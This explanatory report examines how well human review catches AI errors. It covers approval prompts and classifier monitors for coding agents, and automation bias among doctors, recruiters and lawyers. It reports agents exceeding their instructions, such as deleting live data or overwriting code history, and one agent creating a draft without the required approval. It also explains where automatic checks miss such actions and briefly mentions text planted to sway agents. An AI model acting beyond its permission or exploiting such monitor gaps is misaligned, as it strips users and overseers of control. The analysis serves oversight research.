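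The police case gives this argument some support. The report that contained the invented match also said that Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam, a number that Guildford later called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 to the British force in connection with a different match, in Paris. Removing Copilot would not have made the report accurate. Judging the Meta case fairly would require the error rates of both the agent and the engineers who usually answer questions on the forum.

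But a low average error rate can hide frequent errors in the cases that matter most. Suppose one question in 100 concerns a supplier that has planted misleading text, and the assistant gets half of those questions wrong. If the manager still catches a quarter of the assistant's errors, the manager gets 37.5% of these questions wrong (50% × 0.75), almost four times the rate without the assistant. The overall error rate rises only from 3% to about 3.3%. A company that measured only overall accuracy would find that the assistant prevents two-thirds of its employees' mistakes, and would miss the large influence the supplier had gained over the one decision that supplier cared about.

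## What people do with approval prompts

How well human review protects a company depends on the share of problems the reviewer catches. The best measurements for actions come from coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer and ask for approval far more often than an office assistant does. The office assistant may soon ask too, if its Microsoft 365 connector gains write tools.

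### How a coding agent asks

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent may read several files, edit two of them, install a package and run the test, then revise its edit and run the test again. Each step is a separate tool call. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. It shows the call to the developer and waits for an answer. If the developer refuses, the agent learns of the refusal and can try something else.

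Approval prompts multiply because the developer approves individual commands, not the task. Asking the tool to fix a test doesn't settle which commands it may run, and saved approval for one exact command doesn't cover a slightly different one. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that a developer who uses the prompts can't start a large task and walk away. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer says the prompts defeat the point of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

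Approval prompts often give users little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. One such command ran a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it also approved whatever code the script contained. In 80 reports, the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

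### How often users say yes

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer more prompts.

Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. By June, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice lets Claude Code do almost anything.

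These rates alone don't show that people have stopped reading, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. They also don't show whether reviewers catch the dangerous requests. If 1% of requests are dangerous, a developer who refuses all of those and about 2% of the safe ones approves 97% overall, and so does a developer who refuses none of the dangerous ones and about 3% of the safe ones.

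Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This difference doesn't cleanly measure how carefully users review each prompt, because a plan offers more to disagree with. A developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design, but they rarely have a reason to reject a harmless command.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default; some gave more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who did read each request called it exhausting. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true share of careful readers is probably below 47.7%.

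In the survey, 98.1% of respondents were more comfortable granting read-only permissions, and 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. Yet 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These attitudes conflict when an agent asks to read a confidential file, and the reviewer's decision may depend on whether they can tell from the file's name that it is confidential.

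Users who approve fewer actions by hand can still be paying attention. According to Anthropic data reported by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is a sensible way to stop an agent from spending an hour on the wrong design, but it protects much less against a deletion or an upload that takes a second.

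### One dangerous command among the routine ones

To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic arranged this in a controlled study, for which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew it only as a coding study and worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

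Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it, because only the text on the screen had changed.

The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. The margin of error for a sample this size is about plus or minus two percentage points.

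Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, some of the drop may have occurred because testers who had already answered 50 prompts were more likely to be people who click quickly. Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the misses, since about 83% of testers approved the command even near the start. They may already have been in the habit of approving prompts, or they may not have understood what they were reading.

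Auto mode's classifier, which replaces the human reviewer, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, and its block rate did not fall in longer sessions.

### What a tired reviewer adds to an automatic check

A company might reasonably want both a person and an automatic check to review commands. Anthropic published enough counts to work out, by subtraction, what the two would have achieved together. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the check allowed.

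| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The check alone missed 116 commands, or 11.0%. If a command could run only when both the check and the tester allowed it, 110 would still have got through, or 10.4%. Adding human review to the check would therefore catch only six more commands, lowering the miss rate by about half a percentage point, and 1,053 people had to answer prompts throughout a session to achieve that. Adding the check to human review makes a far larger difference, cutting the misses from 910 to 110.

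The testers also did worse on the commands that the check missed, which is where the company would need them. They caught only 5.2% of those commands (6 of 116), compared with 14.6% of the ones it blocked. If the testers and the check had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people too. This is a common problem with layered safeguards, and it means that multiplying the two miss rates underestimates how often both will miss the same command.

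This evidence applies to people answering a long series of prompts about a project they don't own. It doesn't show that human review adds nothing to an automatic check in other settings, such as when a specialist reviews two changes a week to a system they know well.

### How far the result carries over

Anthropic sells the product that won the comparison and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It doesn't report how many different commands the testers saw. If there were only a few, the 937 blocks are a much narrower test of the classifier than 937 different commands would be. It also doesn't report how often the testers or the check refused safe commands, which matters because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The nearest figure is from March, when auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Responding to the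 announcement, Willison accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour, but he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks.

The artificial setting probably made the testers less careful, since they had no database of their own to lose. Studies of browser security warnings have had the same problem. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews a 2007 experiment on a bank's website in which 53% of all participants clicked through a warning, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In a later laboratory study, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through. Developers working on their own code may therefore catch more than 13.6%, though nobody has measured how much more.

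Akhawe and Felt avoided the laboratory by recording what people did with more than 25 million real warnings in Chrome and Firefox in 2013:

| Warning | Share of warnings users clicked through |
|---|---|
| Malware and phishing, both browsers | 9% to 23% |
| Firefox could not verify the site's identity | 33.0% |
| Chrome could not verify the site's identity | 70.2% |

So people do heed many security warnings. The malware and phishing warnings were nearly always right, whereas ordinary configuration mistakes by website owners set off many of the identity warnings. Design may also have mattered. Firefox required three clicks to get past an identity warning and then remembered the exception by default, while Chrome required one click and repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt also found that attention fell as warnings became more frequent.

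Like the Chrome warning, approval prompts are frequent, take one click to dismiss, and nearly always concern something harmless. But an approval prompt for a dangerous command looks the same as the 40 before it, while a browser warning at least signals that something unusual has happened.

People do better under easier conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. In one group, 34 participants approved or refused each of 18 actions, which the prompts described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or announcing on social media that the user was away.

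This group blocked about 60% of the seven unrequested actions, more than four times the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's study. The studies are only loosely comparable, because eighteen prompts in about ten minutes are too few to tire anyone, and participants who see an unrequested action in more than a third of prompts soon learn to look for them. The actions were also milder than a destructive command, and some people may have wanted the $25 airport lounge pass. Still, the result suggests that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on how much people can catch.

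Reducing the number of prompts did not by itself make people read them more closely. Another group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance and saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them. An attacker may also be able to influence what a prompt shows, for example by giving a tool a misleading description.

### Harm in real sessions

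Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in ordinary use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

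Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The share was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are real projects with real consequences, which the controlled study lacked. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so they are hard to interpret. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and ten sessions in each contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all ten harmful ones in each, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes are equally safe. Auto mode might get more flags if, for example, attempts that the classifier blocked also looked suspicious to the safety systems.

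Users also choose their mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for the riskiest work, so manual sessions may involve more live databases that could be damaged. The comparison is consistent with the controlled study and makes it less likely that auto mode's advantage exists only in an artificial project. But it doesn't show that switching modes would cut a given company's serious incidents by more than half.

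### What the automatic check misses

Auto mode runs file reads and searches without review because they can't change anything. It also skips review for edits inside the project folder, which developers can inspect and reverse later. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent's arguments, or text planted in a web page, from influencing it to approve an action. However, it may also leave the classifier unable to tell whether a job number came from a database or the agent guessed it.

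In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate for actions like these could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a set of code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. The fast filter alone missed only 6.6% of these cases but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, so Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer interruptions.

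Vague requests produce much higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the limits were not, such as a request to delete old files that didn't specify whose. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the intended limits, partly because edits inside the project folder, more than a third of all changes, never went to the classifier. Of the excessive actions the classifier did check, it still missed 70%. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were different.

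In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The automatic checks approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. Using stronger models for the checks did not reliably help.

Yang and colleagues traced most of the misses to what the requests left out. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added a sentence stating which files or services the agent could change, the miss rates on those 132 actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. With that sentence included, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs of the same tasks.

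| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Simulated attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, March | Real cases of Claude exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Changes beyond the limits of a vague request | 81% |
| Anthropic, August | Clearly dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% |
| Yang and colleagues, November | Changes beyond the limits of a vague request | 54% |

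The 89% catch rate therefore applies to commands that are obviously dangerous. When an action is wrong only because the files belong to a colleague, the classifier can't detect the problem unless someone has stated whose files they are. A developer might already know, which is the best argument for keeping a person involved. But neither test of vague requests included human reviewers, and a developer who skims a one-line command may not notice whose files it deletes.

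Anthropic's advice reflects these limits. In March, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who actually reviews every action carefully, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is compatible with the 13.6%, provided such reviews are rare and go to someone who knows the system. A company that responds by turning all its prompts back on would recreate the conditions under which the testers failed.

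### When approval stops being the default

Many companies now have per-action approval only if they ask for it. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that version 2.1.283 extended this to every plan. In late October, Anthropic began making it the default in most of its other Claude apps. Administrators can set a different default or turn auto mode off. A security team that approved a coding agent because "a developer approves every command" needs to check whether that is still true.

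An AI tool may act without asking even when its settings require approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely see or control. In Claude's chat product, they set a tool to "Needs approval", and Claude still created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the call as not requiring approval. Claude skipped the prompt only some of the time, so a company that wanted to rely on the setting would have to try the same action repeatedly to find out how often a person sees the prompt.

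## How well professionals catch errors in AI output

Reviewing a draft is different from answering approval prompts. The manager who checks the office assistant's answers has to judge whether they are right, usually knows the subject, and sees a few answers a day instead of hundreds of commands. Doctors, recruiters, bank staff and lawyers review AI output similarly. Researchers have measured how many errors such people catch by giving them output in which the researchers already knew where the mistakes were.

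### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the manager relies on a wrong end date that the assistant gave for the supply contract. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. If the manager asks which contracts need attention this month and the list omits the supply contract, the manager may let the notice period pass without having read a false statement.

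The idea comes from aviation, where autopilots and warning systems removed some pilot errors and introduced others. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to use all the information they have. In a 2010 review in the journal *Human Factors*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained that both errors occur because people with several things to do give less attention to whatever a machine already seems to be handling. Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions did not prevent it.

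### Why people accept wrong answers

Checking takes effort, and most checks find no errors. Suppose the assistant is wrong in 2% of its answers and each check takes five minutes. Even a manager who never misses an error will spend about 250 minutes checking per error found. If the assistant were wrong 20% of the time, that would fall to 25 minutes. A manager therefore has a reason besides laziness to check a reliable tool less often, although the company may still be relying on those checks.

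People are also more likely to miss errors when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers of medical scans miss a larger share of cases as the disease becomes rarer. The same may well apply to someone looking for one wrong date among hundreds of right ones.

The order of events matters too. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first tends to adjust from it instead of forming an independent view, which psychologists call anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, measures this pull with a simple ratio:

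reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

Here "first" is the pathologist's own estimate and "final" is the estimate after seeing the AI's. A pathologist who first says 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 70% and settles on 60% has a reliance of 20 ÷ (10 + 20), or about 0.67. Reliance is 0 if the pathologist ignores the AI's estimate and 1 if they adopt it.

Fear of blame also discourages reviewers from overruling a system. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research finding that people generally judge a harmful action more severely than a harmful failure to act, even when the outcome is the same. Overruling a system is an action, and a reviewer who does it when the system was right has to explain the decision, whereas one who went along with a wrong answer can point to the system.

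### Errors that show and errors that need knowledge

In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed each of 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a figure attributed to an AI, and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why.

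Participants caught 82% of typos, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke one of the task's rules, such as the requirement that a figure cover the whole company. These rules were at the bottom of every screen.

Another result suggests that the 31% doesn't reflect simple deference to AI. One table came with a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know how companies account for purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants handled it correctly, so most of them rejected a right answer that they would have accepted if they were simply deferring. More likely, they couldn't judge either case. The experiment had no group that worked unaided, so it can't show how much the AI label added to the difficulty.

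The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment as evidence that people correct fewer AI errors when a correction takes extra effort. That is accurate but incomplete. Beck and colleagues required half the participants to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. Those participants missed more errors, but they also marked fewer correct figures as wrong. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though this difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model.

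For the office assistant, the types of error matter more than the effort result. A manager with the supply contract open will probably notice if the assistant copied the date from the wrong line, but is less likely to notice that a correctly copied date no longer applies because a renewal clause has taken effect.

### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public. The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an earlier experiment with 9,000 people in nine countries, and included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university. Everyone had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

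In trials where the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups. The headline figures of 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public understate the problem because they are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

The cadets still did much better, but the reason is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may have helped. However, the cadets were also far better at identifying aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing has little reason to keep their answer. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public also took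 the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar.

One finding does suggest better judgement among the cadets. They changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5%) as when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the public sample.

### Doctors given wrong advice

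Medicine provides the best evidence on trained professionals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

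Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. Those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%, and their first choice was right in 76.1% of cases. These averages understate the effect of the errors, because only three of the six cases contained them. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the group with flawed advice chose the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with errors.

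That is a large loss, but it also means physicians often overcame the error. The trial doesn't show how they would have done without AI, because the comparison group received correct advice, which presumably raised its scores.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each first answered 16 multiple-choice questions on their own. They then saw the answer of an AI assistant called CORA, with links to the medical texts it cited, and could revise theirs. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

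In 48 cases, a physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answers in 31 of these cases (64.6%). They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the cited sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so cases with convincing citations may have been harder. Trusting the citations was also sensible on average. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting source, compared with 65.8% when they did not. But a company that asks its assistant to cite sources to make review safer should know that a citation can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

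In the same data, physicians gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) in which CORA was wrong and they had been right. Those 17 cases are only 2.3% of all 736 decisions, so the choice of denominator can easily hide the problem. *Stuck on Suggestions* uses the broader denominator, reporting automation bias as a share of all AI-assisted estimates. This is a fair measure of how often the bias does harm overall, but it is a poor guide to how well people review, because it falls whenever the AI makes fewer mistakes.

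### Mammograms with wrong AI scores

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 27 radiologists. Each rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

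The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the scans correctly when the AI's suggestions were correct and 19.8% when they were wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the scans when the suggestions were wrong.

These widely cited results probably exaggerate the effect. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not test how the radiologists performed without AI, so part of the gap comes from correct suggestions raising scores. Some of the 12 scans may also have been difficult for anyone. The AI in the study was wrong in 30% of cases, and no hospital would knowingly use a system with that error rate.

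*Automation bias in action*, a study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues published in *Radiology* in July 2026, avoids two of these problems. It used a commercial product, and the same people read the same scans first without AI and later with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. The ten readers were from England's public breast-screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports results for 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of those cancers without AI and 39% with it. The two rounds were six weeks apart, and any memory of the scans should have helped the readers the second time.

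This is the clearest measurement of errors of omission, because the AI only failed to mark the tumour and gave no false statement for the reader to reject. The eye-tracking data fit that explanation, although the changes were slight. On those scans, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it, and stayed on each point for slightly less time.

Readers handled false alarms much better. On 14 scans where the AI had marked something harmless, they correctly cleared 39%, up from 21% when they worked alone. In one normal case, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did so with AI, even though it displayed three warnings. The warnings' low scores may have reassured the readers.

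The drop from 71% to 39% suggests that people review what a tool shows them much better than they notice what it leaves out, so the manager whose assistant has omitted a contract from a list may not notice. The figures are not an estimate of what happens in clinics, because the study was a small pilot and about two-thirds of its cases were cancers, whereas well under 1% of women in a screening programme have cancer.

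| Experiment | AI error | Correct despite the error | Correct without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | Wrong figure | 31% to 82%, depending on the error | Not tested |
| Physicians in Pakistan | Wrong diagnosis | About 62% (estimated from the averages) | Not tested |
| Chanda and colleagues | Wrong answer | 64.6% of cases they had right at first | 70.8% of all questions |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong category | 19.8% to 45.5%, depending on experience | Not tested |
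| Ten screening readers | Missed cancer | 39% | 71% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the rows against each other, but all of these groups did better than the testers who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. None of these groups caught errors reliably enough for a company to assume that a reviewed answer is correct.

### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

Reviewers may miss the bias in a recruitment tool that favours men, or in an assistant that favours one supplier, because each recommendation may look reasonable by itself. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent this kind of harm. Its study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

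Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken a test of arithmetic or of trustworthiness with money, and participants earned more if they chose well. One group of 460 decided alone. Another 474 got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

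Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, which discriminated. Those who decided without AI somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led participants to discriminate against women and against Italian applicants. The warning evidently did not protect the applicants.

Yet these professionals often went against the AI. Even when it gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust advice from a machine, rather than automation bias. Participants overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences.

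The two findings are compatible. A weak influence still shifts the outcome if it is always in the same direction, and the overseers rejected many recommendations but did not single out the biased ones. IMDA suggests that companies track how often reviewers reject what an AI proposes. An employer doing this with these overseers would have seen a very high rejection rate and might have concluded that human review was working, while the tool was changing who got hired.

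### Rejecting correct advice

Reviewers can also do harm by overruling a system that is right. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

The medical trials show a less obvious form of the same failure. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 alongside their usual references and others only the references. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group. So the physicians with GPT-4 had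 better answers available but made little use of them.

Newer trials show more encouraging results for doctors using AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a later trial on patient care, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and a 2026 trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the physician. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies reached a similar conclusion. It also reports that about three-quarters of studies on algorithm aversion found such aversion, most strongly among highly trained experts.

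Kahn and colleagues also report aversion in about 45% of trials for both cadets and the public. This number is not usable because it counts every trial in which the AI was right and the participant did not switch, including those in which the participant had already answered correctly.

Rejected advice changes the arithmetic of review. The earlier model of the manager's error rate assumed that the manager accepts every correct answer. Let *f* be the share of correct answers that the manager wrongly overrules. With *w* as the assistant's error rate and *c* as the catch rate, the error rate after review becomes:

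*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)*f*

Suppose the assistant gets 4% of answers wrong, and the manager catches a quarter of those errors but overrules 2% of the correct answers. The manager misses errors in 3% of all answers and introduces errors in another 1.92%, so about 4.9% end up wrong, more than the 4% without review. At this catch rate, review helps only if the manager overrules fewer than about 1% of correct answers.

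Something similar happened with the dermatologists. The counts that Chanda and colleagues published imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians who used it reached 82.6%, because they rejected its correct advice in 61 of the 171 cases where their own first answer was wrong. They would have made fewer mistakes on these questions if they had accepted all of its advice. This doesn't justify removing the doctors, because exam questions leave out most of what a doctor learns from a patient, and a total count treats every mistake as equally serious. But a review step can add errors, so a company should measure both the errors that review corrects and the errors it adds before assuming that review makes a good tool safer.

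### Where review worked

Human review worked nearly as well as its advocates hope in one trial of lung pathologists. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help and that the AI was wrong in 120 of them. Twelve diagnoses, equal to a tenth of the AI's errors, met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. Accuracy fell in 32 diagnoses and improved in a larger number. The pathologists were specialists with the tissue images on screen, so they could check each AI answer directly.

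AI also helped radiologists in a study described by the Radiological Society of North America. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. They detected cancer more accurately with AI than without it and took no longer. This is consistent with the 39%, which came only from cancers that the AI had missed, because a tool can help on most scans and still make readers less accurate on the few where it fails.

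The right advice can also make people's decisions fairer. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without legal training to make mock parole decisions. They showed less sex and ethnic bias when they had AI recommendations and a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias than when they decided alone. However, the researchers had balanced the recommendations in advance, so unlike the European professionals, the participants did not have to catch a discriminatory system.

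### Evidence from ordinary work

Reviewers in laboratory studies are told to check the AI's output, but in ordinary work the check may be a formality. Outsiders usually find this out only after something has gone wrong.

Hospitals have used software to read heart tracings for decades. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of cases in which the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. Clinicians therefore caught about three-quarters of the errors, a higher rate than in most of the experiments, perhaps because doctors can read the tracing themselves.

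Lawyers have an explicit duty to check what they file, and checking whether a case exists takes only a minute or two. Yet by the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 court decisions about invented material in his public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. Many involved people representing themselves, but many also involved lawyers. The database can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing.

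In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known of these cases, two lawyers failed to catch several court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline. When he asked it whether one of the decisions was real, it answered that it was. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading any of the cases it cited. The airline's lawyers, who had a reason to want the filing to be wrong, could not find the invented decisions. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. The effort of checking can hardly explain this failure, because Schwartz told the court that he had not realised ChatGPT could make up cases.

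ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that software at the US health insurer Cigna flagged claims where the treatment did not match an approved list of diagnoses. Company doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said that the system speeds up payment to doctors.

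The software was a simple matching program, not a language model, and the review times do not show how many denials were wrong. A doctor formally approved each denial, but no doctor can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so this review could not have caught many of the errors the software may have made.

Military targeting is harder to judge from outside. Early reports about Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to search lists of suspected combatants, suggested that officers had only seconds to approve a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong, and attribute the outcomes to the confidence levels commanders chose to accept.

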